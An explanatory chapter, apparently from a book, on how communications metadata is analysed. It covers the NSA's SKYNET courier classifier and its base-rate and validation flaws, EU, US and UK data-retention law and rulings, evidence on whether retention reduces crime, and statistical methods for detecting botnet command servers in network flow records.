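The officials at the briefing said that the caution of the courier and his brother strengthened the belief that they were worth following. The house had the same effect. It was about eight times as large as its neighbours and worth about a million dollars, but it had no telephone or internet connection, and the brothers had no obvious source of wealth.

Many homes in Pakistan had no phone line, so the lack of one was weak evidence by itself, though it was stronger for an expensive house. Suppose that 2% of expensive houses had no line for innocent reasons, and that a house hiding bin Laden would certainly have none. A missing line would then be 50 times as likely at his hiding place as at an innocent expensive house. If analysts had begun by giving the courier's house a 1% chance of sheltering bin Laden, the missing line would have raised it to about 34%. The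 missing line was useful because the courier had already led agents to the house, whereas a search of 100,000 expensive houses for missing lines would have produced about 2,000 innocent ones.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) also looked for little-used phones in call records. Its SKYNET program searched Pakistani call records for suspicious patterns, and Edward Snowden leaked two sets of slides about it. One set, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET* (2015), lists behaviours of interest that include low use, receiving calls without making any, frequently switching the phone off, and excessive swapping of SIM cards or handsets. An example from November 2011 lists phones that had travelled between Peshawar and Lahore, including low-use phones that had few contacts and only text messages and calls of zero length.

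Plenty of innocent people use their phones in these ways. A grandmother may keep a phone only so that her family can ring her, and someone with an unreliable electricity supply may switch their phone off to save the battery. If 1% of 55 million phones only received calls, a search for this behaviour alone would flag 550,000. A courier could also avoid the search by making ordinary calls, though he would leave more records of where he had been and whom he knew.

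### How SKYNET scored a phone

The other set of slides, dated 5 June 2012, describes a machine-learning experiment. The analysts had a handful of phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to find other phones used in similar ways. They chose not to trace calls outward from known suspects, so the method could in principle find a courier who had never called one.

They scanned about 55 million "selectors", here meaning phone identifiers, that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. This is not quite 55 million people, because someone with two SIM cards could appear twice. The records came in bulk from Pakistan's main phone companies, though the slides do not explain how the NSA got them. (Its collection of Americans' call records was a separate programme.)

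The analysts first turned each phone's records into 80 features, or measurements. One was the number of different cells a phone had used, which was higher for the couriers than for typical phones. Other parts of SKYNET searched for particular journeys. An analyst could ask who had gone from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, whom they called on arrival, and who had travelled with them.

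The first method averaged the known couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close it came to that average. When set to find half the couriers, it also flagged 20% of the other phones, which would be 11 million in the full data. The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

A decision tree classifies a phone through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it used more than forty cells in a month and then whether it made fewer than five calls. One tree can easily fit the quirks of the examples used to build it. A random forest therefore combines the results of many trees, each built from a random part of the records and features. In the simplest version, a phone that 70 out of 100 trees classify as a courier's gets a score of 0.7. Analysts choose a threshold and flag every phone above it. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent people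 but misses more couriers.

With its threshold set to miss half the known couriers, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. The analysts then added more phones to the training data, choosing mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". The false-positive rate fell to 0.008%.

### Fifty couriers among thousands of other people

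A false-positive rate of 0.008% sounds excellent, but couriers are extremely rare. Suppose there were 100 of them among the 55 million phones, which is a base rate of one in 550,000. The chance that a flagged phone really belongs to a courier is

P = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, d is the share of couriers detected and f is the false-positive rate. With d at 50%, the software finds 50 couriers in either version. The first version also flags about 99,000 other phones, and the second about 4,400.

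Suppose the analysts then apply a second test that flags 80% of the couriers and 1% of everyone else. If its errors are independent of the software's, the results are as follows.

| | 0.18% version | 0.008% version |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent phones flagged | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Couriers flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that a flagged phone is a courier's | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Innocent phones left after second test | 990 | 44 |
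| Couriers left after second test | 40 | 40 |
| Chance that a remaining phone is a courier's | 3.9% | 48% |

A second test, unremarkable on its own, raises the chance that a flagged person is a courier from about one in ninety to nearly one in two. Without the second test, the software would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million to do as well.

This result depends heavily on the second test being independent of the first. Suppose the second test checks for long journeys and frequent changes of SIM card. The software has already selected phones for such behaviour, so the test might wrongly pass 20% of the flagged phones instead of 1%. That would leave 880 innocent phones alongside the couriers' 40, and the chance that any one of them belonged to a courier would be only 4.3%. A report from an informant or the content of a call would be a better second test, because neither comes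 from the movements that the software has already scored.

The assumption of 100 couriers also matters, and nobody outside the intelligence services can check it. If there were 1,000, about one in ten of the phones the better version flagged would belong to a courier.

### A test with seven phones

The calculations so far assume that the error rates are accurate. After the technology site Ars Technica criticized the program in 2016, Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method. He objected that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and that the validation was inadequate.

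The NSA had seven known courier phones, each identified by a phone number and a SIM card. It held out one phone at a time, trained the software on the other six, and checked whether the software could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones. This is a sensible way to test with few examples, but seven results are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the software finds four of seven, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 18% to 90%.

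The false-positive rate is better established because it was estimated from 100,000 phones. But a rate of 0.008% means only eight of those phones were false positives, so chance variation alone could put the number of false alarms among the full 55 million anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

A worse problem is that the seven phones may not have been independent cases. The slides don't establish that the phones belonged to seven different people, and according to one of them, al-Qaeda groups "mostly stay together" when the software sorts phones by behaviour. If some of the couriers worked together, the software could find a held-out phone because it had been trained on a colleague's. It would then be good at finding more members of a known group but might fail to find couriers who worked differently.

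The known couriers were the ones whose phones the NSA had managed to identify. Couriers as careful as al-Kuwaiti are probably missing from such a sample, so the software would have learned mainly from less careful ones.

One early result depended heavily on which other phones the couriers' phones were compared with. At first, the simple averaging method missed 10 to 20% of couriers when set to wrongly flag the same percentage of other phones. It performed "much worse" when the analysts restricted the comparison to phones seen in Pakistan that had not left the region. The analysts deserve credit for making and reporting this harder comparison.

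The slides also give a flattering measure of how high the couriers ranked, the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by each courier's position. It was about 1/10 for the first random forest. One phone in second place, another in fifth and five far down the list would give that figure, so it doesn't mean that couriers typically came tenth. The ranking also covered only 100,000 phones. A courier with nine phones above him in that ranking could expect to have about 5,000 above him in the full data.

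The best evidence for the software comes from the scan of all 55 million phones. According to the copy of the slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones. A random 500 would have included 0.64 monitored phones on average, so the software did far better than chance at finding phones of interest to the NSA. But this version had been trained partly on phones from the NSA's intelligence reports. When those phones were left out of the training data, only 5 of the top 500 were already being monitored. The software may have learned to recognise the kind of person analysts already watched, which is easier than finding unknown couriers.

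The 21 were not all couriers, either. The Intercept reports that the visible part of the list includes people supposedly affiliated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". Nobody has published whether analysts investigated the other 479 phones or, if they did, what they found.

### The journalist who travelled like a courier

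The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's office in Islamabad. The slide gives his terrorist watch-list number and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera". Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden more than once and received tapes from him for broadcast. A man with a half-covered face handed him one in 2002, and someone left another at the office gate in 2004.

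A reply to the critics in The Guardian calls the result a striking success. The software searched for people who travelled to al-Qaeda members, spoke with them and carried their messages, and Zaidan did all of these things. Following him would also have been useful for finding bin Laden, who warned in a letter of May 2010 that someone might be monitoring journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan".

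This is a fair defence of the score, but it does not justify the label. The features described how Zaidan travelled and used his phone, which could not show whether he was serving al-Qaeda or reporting on it, because both require many of the same journeys and contacts. The CPJ (2015), a press freedom group, pointed out that the pattern seemed to reflect a journalist's normal contact with sources. Zaidan told The Intercept (*Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda*, 2015) that he had published his interviews and lived openly in Islamabad, where anyone with an objection could have come and asked him.

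The software probably did not produce the label. Zaidan already had a watch-list number, so the government must have had a file on him, though the slides contain no evidence for what it said. The danger is that the file and the score can seem to confirm each other. The analysts could count the software's selection of Zaidan as a success because he was on the watch list, and an official reading the file could then take his high score as further evidence against him. If the government had listed him because of his contacts, the file and the score would rest largely on the same evidence.

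### Leads or targets?

The Guardian piece argues that the scores were meant only to produce leads for human analysts, and agrees that a kill list made this way would be terrible. It gives about 15,000 false positives for the better version, apparently by applying the rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of the 55 million phones. The slides support the idea that analysts reviewed the results. One calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and decide which to pursue, and courier models are only one item in a longer list of analyses. Jim Treinen, a security researcher quoted by SC Magazine, also expected the software to be advisory, "or at least I would hope so".

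A ranking used this way can be valuable even if most of the people near the top are innocent. If checking a phone takes an analyst an hour, the top 500 would take one analyst about three months of full-time work, while the 99,000 flagged by the first version would take about fifty years. Finding a few real couriers among the 500 could justify the effort. The checks would still intrude on the innocent people on the list, since checking a phone may mean listening to its owner's calls or searching through his contacts.

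Ars Technica went further and suggested that SKYNET's scores could have led American drones to kill thousands of innocent people, but there is no public evidence that anyone used the scores to choose targets. The slides present the courier experiment as preliminary, and the NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about the program. We don't know whether the classifier ever went into regular use, whether it found any unknown couriers, or what other evidence analysts required before acting on a score.

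The Guardian piece argues that a link to strikes would make no sense, because "you don't blow up your leads". This is plausible for a courier who might still lead to someone important, but an agency can change its mind about a lead, so the argument doesn't show that nobody on the list was ever attacked. The piece also argues that the NSA could not be so stupid, which is not evidence. The United States certainly used metadata in its strikes. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and according to The Intercept, other leaked documents show that metadata often helped to identify drone targets. But none of this shows that the courier classifier supplied any of the names.

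Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a list of people it might kill. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in 2018, in *Zaidan v. Trump*. The judge assumed that he was on a SKYNET list but called it speculation that this had put him on a kill list, noting that he had not alleged a strike on anyone on the SKYNET list. Because the ruling was about what Zaidan had alleged, it did not establish that the two lists were unconnected.

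The judge let another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, proceed with his case because he alleged five narrow escapes from air strikes in Syria. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence for national security reasons. According to the campaign group Reprieve, the judge held that this prevented the court from ruling on Kareem's claim, so the government never had to disclose any evidence it had against him.

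## Who may keep and search communications metadata?

Captain Eid could search four months of Lebanese phone records because the phone companies still had them. If the companies had deleted each record after a week, he would have found almost nothing. Monitoring the phones from then on would not have helped either, because several of the conspirators had thrown theirs away after the attack.

Without stored records, the police can monitor a suspect's calls from the day they identify him, but they can't find out whom he called last month. The law therefore has to settle whether a company must keep everyone's records (retention) and who may look at them (access). Under a compromise known as "quick freeze", the police order a company to preserve what it still holds about a particular person or event. This works only if they act before the company deletes the data.

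### Five European rulings

In 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London, the European Union adopted the Data Retention Directive. According to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*, the directive made companies keep data on the source, destination, time, duration and type of each communication, and on the location of mobile phones, for six months to two years.

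The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate reason to keep data, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to any crime, and set no proper limits on access. The ruling did not automatically cancel the national laws implementing the directive.

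In *Tele2 and Watson* (2016), which concerned national laws in Sweden and the United Kingdom, the Court held that governments may not require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. Governments may still require companies to keep data limited to particular people, places or periods. A court or independent body must normally approve access to the data.

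In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the Court allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a genuine and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. It also allowed companies to keep everyone's source IP addresses (the addresses from which people connect) to fight serious crime, and customers' identity details to fight any crime.

Germany argued in *SpaceNet* (2022) that its law was different because it limited storage to ten weeks for traffic data and four weeks for location data. The Court rejected this because even a few weeks of data can reveal a great deal about someone's private life. Targeted retention, quick freeze and the exceptions it allowed in 2020 remained lawful.

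The 2024 ruling, *La Quadrature du Net II*, concerned a French authority that pursued people who illegally shared copyrighted works. The Court held that companies may keep everyone's IP addresses, even to help investigate ordinary offences, if they store them in a "watertight" way, separate from other data, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of a person's life.

| Data | National security | Serious crime | Ordinary crime |
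|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Everyone's, for a limited time during a serious threat | Targeted retention or quick freeze only | No compulsory retention |
| Source IP addresses | Everyone's | Everyone's, for a limited time | Everyone's, if strictly separated from other data |
| Customers' identity details | Everyone's | Everyone's | Everyone's |

Investigators may use retained data only for the purpose that justified keeping them or for a more important one. They therefore may not use records kept for national security to investigate an ordinary murder, even if the records would identify the murderer.

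Some governments have found ways around this. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, cite a legal scholar's argument that France is "creatively exploiting" the national security exception, because its authorities have declared a continuous threat since 1994. France also appears to let police freeze data kept for national security and then use them in criminal cases. Campaigners say the "targeted" laws in Belgium and Denmark cover everyone.

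One practical reason governments resist targeted retention is that they must choose the targets before the crime. In Beirut, a rule covering the area around parliament might have preserved call records from the phones used to follow Hariri, but it would have missed most of the calls in the southern suburbs that helped the court attribute Green 071 to Merhi.

The rules may soon become looser. On 3 September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on a Belgian law of 2022. According to the Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he thought several parts of the law unlawful, but proposed that watertight separation, which already applies to IP addresses, be extended to all traffic and location data. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

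If they agree with him, governments could require companies to keep far more data, but investigators might be able to do less with it. Eid could not have combined locations and correspondents if the Lebanese companies had been required to keep them strictly apart.

### The Commission's plan for a new law

The European Commission has been preparing a replacement for the 2006 directive. It planned to finish an assessment of the likely effects in the first quarter of 2026 and said a proposal could follow by the end of June. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that the assessment was still unpublished in July 2026, and describes the prospects as more uncertain because at least one influential member state had reservations. The Commission now has another reason to wait, because the Belgian judgment could change what a new law may require.

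Most governments want companies to keep data for about a year, and at least six months. Many also want the law to cover messaging apps. heise online's *Data Retention* reports that several are considering a retention duty for WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and Threema. This would be a bigger change for messaging apps than for phone companies, which already create call records for their own purposes. Signal's "sealed sender" feature hides the sender of a message from Signal's own servers. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says such services could not keep the required records without redesigning their systems.

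### When do American police need a warrant?

American law has developed around the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police without a warrant had asked a phone company to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from his home. The Supreme Court held that they did not need a warrant, because the suspect had voluntarily given the numbers to the company by dialling them. As CCIA, a technology trade association, points out, the third-party doctrine originated in this case and an earlier one about bank records. Under the doctrine, people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a business.

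The police in *Smith* recorded only calls made after they suspected him. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI looked back over 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations, an average of 101 a day, and found that his phone had been near several of the robberies. The Court held that this was a search and generally required a warrant. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records were so revealing and people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. It also stressed that such records let police "travel back in time" and cover everyone, including people nobody suspected at the time.

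Unlike the FBI in *Carpenter*, the police in *Chatrie* had no suspect. A man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, on 20 May 2019, and the police could not identify him from witnesses or camera footage. Twenty-five days after the robbery, they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google's Location History service had been recording users' positions about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres.

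Google first supplied locations, without names, for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union in the half-hour before and after the robbery. The police picked out some of these phones and received two hours of movements for each, including those outside the circle. They then narrowed the list again and asked for names. Google gave them three, including Okello Chatrie's.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. Justice Kagan replied that even a short record can reveal private activities, and that people do not give up their privacy by using their phones in the ordinary way.

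The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the court of appeals. Justice Jackson would have ruled the warrant invalid because Google and the police decided whose data to examine more closely without a judge's supervision. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the ruling, since courts usually admit evidence that police collected in good faith under a warrant.

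The ruling still matters, because Eid and the Milan police began with essentially this kind of search. American police now need a warrant to search app data this way, and no one knows whether such a warrant can be valid. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It can no longer answer them for Location History, because in July 2025, before the judges had ruled on the method, it moved that data from its servers to users' devices.

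### The Section 215 programme

The US government's largest known collection of domestic phone records relied on *Smith v. Maryland*. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From May 2006 the court accepted that phone companies' entire call records were relevant, because the NSA could not know in advance which ones it would need. The companies sent the NSA new records every day, and it kept them for five years. The records included the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not their content or the customers' names.

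An analyst could search the records only by starting from a "seed", a number that NSA officials reasonably suspected was linked to a foreign terrorist group. The analyst could then trace contacts up to three steps, or "hops", from the seed. If each number had 50 contacts not already counted, one seed would lead to 50 numbers at the first hop, 2,500 more at the second and 125,000 more at the third.

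Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the programme in June 2013. The following January, President Obama required the court to approve each seed and limited searches to two hops, which removes 98% of the numbers in this example.

Judges disagreed about whether the programme was legal. In December 2013 a federal judge in Washington found it probably unconstitutional, while another in New York upheld it, relying on *Smith*. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, but did not decide whether it was constitutional. The court rejected the argument that everyone's records were "relevant" merely because some might become useful later.

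Congress replaced the programme in June 2015 with the USA Freedom Act, and the NSA's bulk collection ended that November. The phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those within two hops of a particular target. Even so, the government reported receiving more than 500 million records, including duplicates, in 2017 under orders covering 40 targets.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record it had obtained under the new system, because companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in March 2020. That September another appeals court held in *United States v. Moalin* that the original programme had broken the surveillance statute and might well have been unconstitutional.

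The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members had access to classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the five members called for an end to the programme. The other two considered it lawful and gave more weight to its use in quickly checking whether a foreign plot had any American connections.

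The replacement did little better. The board reported in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million in four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. One of those leads led to a new investigation.

The FBI could already obtain a known suspect's records through ordinary legal orders, so the board's results measure what the NSA gained by also holding everyone else's, not whether phone records are useful against terrorists. The gain was very small for a programme that ran for nine years and held the records of millions of people. Searching outward from known suspects did at least avoid most of the false alarms produced by searching a whole population for suspicious behaviour.

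### Retention in the United Kingdom

Britain has kept a broader system than the EU rulings would allow. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can order a phone or internet company to keep communications data for up to twelve months if a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, approves. The data can include internet connection records, which show which service a device connected to but not which pages its user read.

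At first, police forces and many other public bodies could approve their own requests for the data. After *Tele2 and Watson*, and a High Court case brought by the campaign group Liberty in 2018, the government limited most requests in criminal investigations to serious crime and created an independent office to approve them. Later rulings by the EU's Court of Justice do not bind British courts, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. In 2024 Parliament widened the powers again, allowing the intelligence services and the National Crime Agency to search connection records for unknown people who had used specified services during a specified period. Before this, they generally had to know more about the person or the connection.

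Britain is still subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on an older British law in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The case was about bulk interception, in which an intelligence agency copies large volumes of traffic from cables and then searches it. The judges held that this can be lawful with safeguards at every stage. They found that the British system had violated the right to privacy because nobody independent of the government had approved the warrants, applications had not described the kinds of search terms the agency would use, and terms linked to particular people had needed no separate approval. They also refused to assume that collecting metadata is less intrusive than collecting content.

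### Does retention help solve crimes?

Old records have helped to solve individual crimes. Ayyash's conviction and the identification of the CIA team in Milan both depended on them. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, say that companies routinely delete traffic data before investigators ask for them, which delays or derails cases. But a list of successes doesn't show how many of the crimes the police would have solved anyway, or how many of the records companies would have kept for their own purposes.

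Few statistics are available to settle this. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that police forces could not say in how many cases metadata had been decisive, though some officers described an indirect benefit. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be of considerable importance to the police, but acknowledged that no empirical data had demonstrated it.

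Germany provided a natural test when its Constitutional Court struck down the national retention law in March 2010. In a 2012 study, the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law compared clear-up rates, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. It found no sign that losing the data had lowered German rates, or that Switzerland, which had retention, solved a larger share of crimes. However, the study covered only a short period after the ruling. Overall rates could also hide an effect on the few kinds of crime, such as online child abuse, in which an IP address may be the only lead.

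The best evidence that retention reduces crime is a 2026 academic study, which Mildebrath and González Vidal summarise. It covered eleven EU countries from 2000 to 2019 and found that crime fell significantly after a country introduced retention. The fall began at least a year later and grew over time. The study attributes it to deterrence, because people believed they were being watched, rather than to more arrests. This would explain why the German clear-up rates showed no effect. But many EU countries introduced retention within a few years of one another because of the directive, which makes it hard to separate the effect of retention from other things that were reducing crime at the time.

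If the deterrence explanation is right, it also strengthens the main objection to retention. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court worried that people would feel their private lives were under constant surveillance. If that feeling deters burglars, it may also deter people from ringing an addiction helpline or a journalist, and crime statistics would not measure that harm.

Thieves also target stored records. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool* warns that all retained data are vulnerable to cyberattacks, and the Salt Typhoon hackers have already stolen call records from American companies. Deleting records sooner limits what an intruder can take. A year of records lets him reconstruct roughly four times as much of each customer's past as three months of records would.

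The evidence is most useful on how long to store metadata. Figures that EU governments supplied for a 2011 review showed that about 70% of the data police requested were no more than three months old, and about 90% no more than six. These figures probably understate the demand for older data, since police rarely ask for records they know a company has deleted. Requests also differ in importance, and investigators often discover fraud and child abuse long after they occur.

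Even so, extending storage from six months to a year doubles the amount of data at risk and, on these figures, could help with at most another tenth of requests. Italy in effect requires companies to keep phone and internet records for six years so that investigators can use them in cases of terrorism and organised crime. Companies cannot know in advance whose records will be needed in such cases, so they have to keep everyone's.

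## How are hidden command servers found in network traffic?

Internet providers and large organisations also keep flow records, which are summaries of connections, to protect their own networks. Security staff can search these records for computers that an outsider is controlling. A botnet is a group of such computers ("bots") infected with the same malicious software. The person who controls them, the botmaster, uses them to send spam, steal passwords or flood websites with traffic.

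The botmaster cannot build every future order into the software, so the bots must stay in contact with him. In many early botnets, they stayed logged in to a chat channel where he typed commands. Others fetch a file of commands from a web server. *BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) mentions a bot that did so every five seconds. Shutting down the command-and-control server cuts the botmaster off from his bots, so some botnets have no central server. According to *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008), bots in the Storm botnet searched for command files on one another's machines, so they contacted one another frequently.

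Unlike SOE's agents, who could receive instructions from BBC broadcasts without transmitting anything, a bot has to send a request to fetch a file of instructions, and the network it is on can record the connection.

A bot's connections to its command server differ from those a person makes. They often occur at regular intervals because a timer starts each one. The messages tend to be similar in size, since most repeat the same request for instructions and the same reply that there are none. Several machines in one office may contact a server that nobody else there uses. They may do so all night, or keep trying after the server has gone offline, when a person would have given up.

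Name lookups can also reveal a bot. Before a computer can connect to a site by name, it asks a name server for the site's IP address. Some bots generate long lists of meaningless names and look them up until one works, which produces a burst of failed lookups. Flow records don't include the names, so analysts need the name server's log. Too few lookups can also be suspicious, because a real web page usually makes the browser look up several other sites for pictures and advertisements. *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries* (Alageel and Maffeis, 2025) found that legitimate traffic produced up to 18 lookups, while most malware produced no more than six.

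### A connection every 300 seconds

Suppose an office computer makes eleven connections to each of two outside servers. These are the invented intervals between them:

| Server | Seconds between connections | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown server | 298, 304, 301, 295, 303, 299, 306, 297, 302, 295 | 300 | 4 |
| News site | 4, 11, 2, 65, 7, 1,490, 3, 28, 380, 1,010 | 300 | 499 |

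The average interval is the same for both, but the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is about 1% of the average for the unknown server and 166% for the news site. Someone reading the news opens several pages in quick succession and then goes to a meeting. People almost never produce intervals as regular as those in the first row.

This test can fail if a program makes two connections each time, two seconds apart. The intervals then alternate between 2 and 298 seconds, so the average is 150 and the standard deviation is 148. The program still connects on a fixed schedule, but the large standard deviation makes it look irregular.

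Autocorrelation solves this by comparing the traffic with a copy of itself shifted in time. The analyst divides the day into one-minute slots and counts the connections in each. If x(t) is the count in slot t and μ is the average count, the match at a shift of d slots is

R(d) = Σ (x(t) − μ)(x(t − d) − μ) / Σ (x(t) − μ)²

A program that connects every 300 seconds gives the series 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Over a long record, R is close to 1 at shifts of five, ten and fifteen slots, but about −0.25 at shifts of one to four. If the program makes two connections each time, every 1 becomes a 2 and R stays the same. Small delays push some connections into the next slot, which lowers the peaks but doesn't remove them. A frequency analysis, which breaks the series into regular cycles, would show the same pattern as a peak at one cycle every 300 seconds.

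Gu, Zhang and Lee tested autocorrelation on four web-based bots they had built to imitate known ones. It detected all four, even after they added random delays of up to 10% of the interval and some stray packets. It missed another bot that connected at random times.

The bigger problem is that many harmless programs also run on timers. Update software, like a bot, regularly checks a distant server for anything new. In just over five hours of ordinary campus traffic, autocorrelation flagged 52 websites, about 0.7% of the web servers in the recordings. One was a site that two computers kept checking for bus times. An analyst can whitelist such sites. A big company's update server is easy to recognise because so many computers use it, but the update server of a small firm with one customer in the building looks much more like a botnet's server.

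### Comparing machines with one another

Gu, Zhang and Lee designed their main method, BotSniffer, to avoid relying on one machine's timing. It groups all the computers that contact the same server and checks whether they act together. If more than half of them start sending spam or scanning for vulnerable machines within the same few minutes, they form what the researchers call a dense crowd.

One crowd could be a coincidence, so BotSniffer combines the evidence from several periods. Suppose a botnet would produce a dense crowd in 80% of periods and an ordinary group of users in 20%. Each crowd then multiplies the odds of a botnet by four, and each period without one divides them by four. BotSniffer's error limits are 0.5% false alarms and 1% missed botnets, so it raises an alarm once the odds have grown 198-fold. Four crowds in a row are enough, because 4⁴ is 256. This calculation assumes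 that the periods are independent, but a network fault, for example, could make innocent computers act alike in several consecutive periods.

The program detected all eight botnets in the test. It raised 11 false alarms among 6,848 servers in 189 days of chat traffic, all from a supplementary check on single machines rather than from comparing groups. In one case, several people in a chat channel had sent rows of @ signs at about the same time. However, the researchers had built or modified five of the eight botnets and run them themselves.

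BotMiner, published the same year, can group bots even if they contact different servers or only one another. It describes each computer's daily traffic to each destination by connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second, and groups computers with similar patterns. It separately groups computers that do similar suspicious things, such as scanning or sending spam. Computers that fall into both kinds of group are probably bots, because an uninfected computer may share a bot's traffic pattern by chance but is less likely to be sending spam as well.

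To test BotMiner, Gu, Perdisci and colleagues added recordings of eight botnets to real traffic from their campus at Georgia Tech. BotMiner found 372 of the 374 bots, and on ten days of normal traffic it wrongly flagged at most nine computers a day, about 1%. The detection rate is a little generous, because for the largest botnet, with 259 bots, the researchers had only the command traffic and assumed that the scanning would have been easy to detect. The method also works only if at least two bots in the same network are doing visible damage, so it isn't designed to find a single infected computer that quietly copies documents for a spy.

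Message sizes can identify command traffic from a single machine. Dietrich, Rossow and Pohlmann's *CoCoSpot* used the sequence of message lengths to recognise over 88% of command connections, with fewer than 0.1% false positives, even when the botnet encrypted its messages. The method compares new traffic with recorded traffic from known botnets, much as radio analysts compared a new signal with recordings of known operators.

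### Searching an internet provider's records

An office network may have only a few bots, while an internet provider may carry traffic from hundreds of machines contacting the same server. *Disclosure* (Bilge, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2012) therefore searched providers' flow records for the servers instead of the infected computers. Its program, a random forest like the one in SKYNET, used connection sizes, the regularity of each client's visits, the number of unanswered connections and the variation in traffic between day and night.

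The researchers tested the detector on a European university network with 1.2 billion flow records a day, and on the network of a large provider in the United States and Japan that recorded only one flow in 10,000. At a 1% false-positive rate, it found 64% of the known command servers in the university network and 67% in the provider's. With no false positives allowed, it found about one in three.

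These rates did not hold for the rest of the traffic. At the 1% setting, the program flagged 12,383 of the 53,426 servers it examined in the university network, or 23%. A true false-positive rate of 1% would have produced about 530 false alarms, and only 892 known command servers had appeared in that network's traffic. The program's training examples of harmless servers came from the world's most popular websites. Most servers are nothing like those, which probably explains many of the extra alarms.

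The researchers then discarded servers in parts of the internet with a good reputation and used the strictest setting. This left 111 suspects from a week of traffic, few enough to check by hand. The paper's introduction describes all 111 as verified, but the researchers found outside evidence of malware for only 36. At least ten appeared legitimate, and many others had gone offline by the time of the check, about three weeks later.

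### Networks the software has never seen

Recent studies report much higher scores, but often only on traffic from the same source as the training data. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest classified 95% of one data set correctly and 99.8% of another when trained on part of the same set. Its performance dropped sharply when trained on one set and tested on the other. The data covered attacks in general, not just botnets.

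*BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) reports a similar result for botnets of connected devices such as cameras. The researchers held out one data set at a time, trained their program on the others and tested it on the one held out. They measured the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of malicious traffic found. The average was 0.56, the score of a program that finds 56% of the malicious traffic and has 44% false alarms among those it raises. Earlier papers had reported more than 0.99 on a single popular data set. The 0.56 is probably somewhat too low, because one part of the program keeps random settings for any data set it has not trained on. The researchers still conclude that the program needs retraining on local traffic, or additions to its design, before anyone uses it in a new network.

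*Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) also tested models on four botnet data sets and found that they did poorly outside the one they were trained on. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews earlier studies and calls such failures a recurring property of network intrusion detection.

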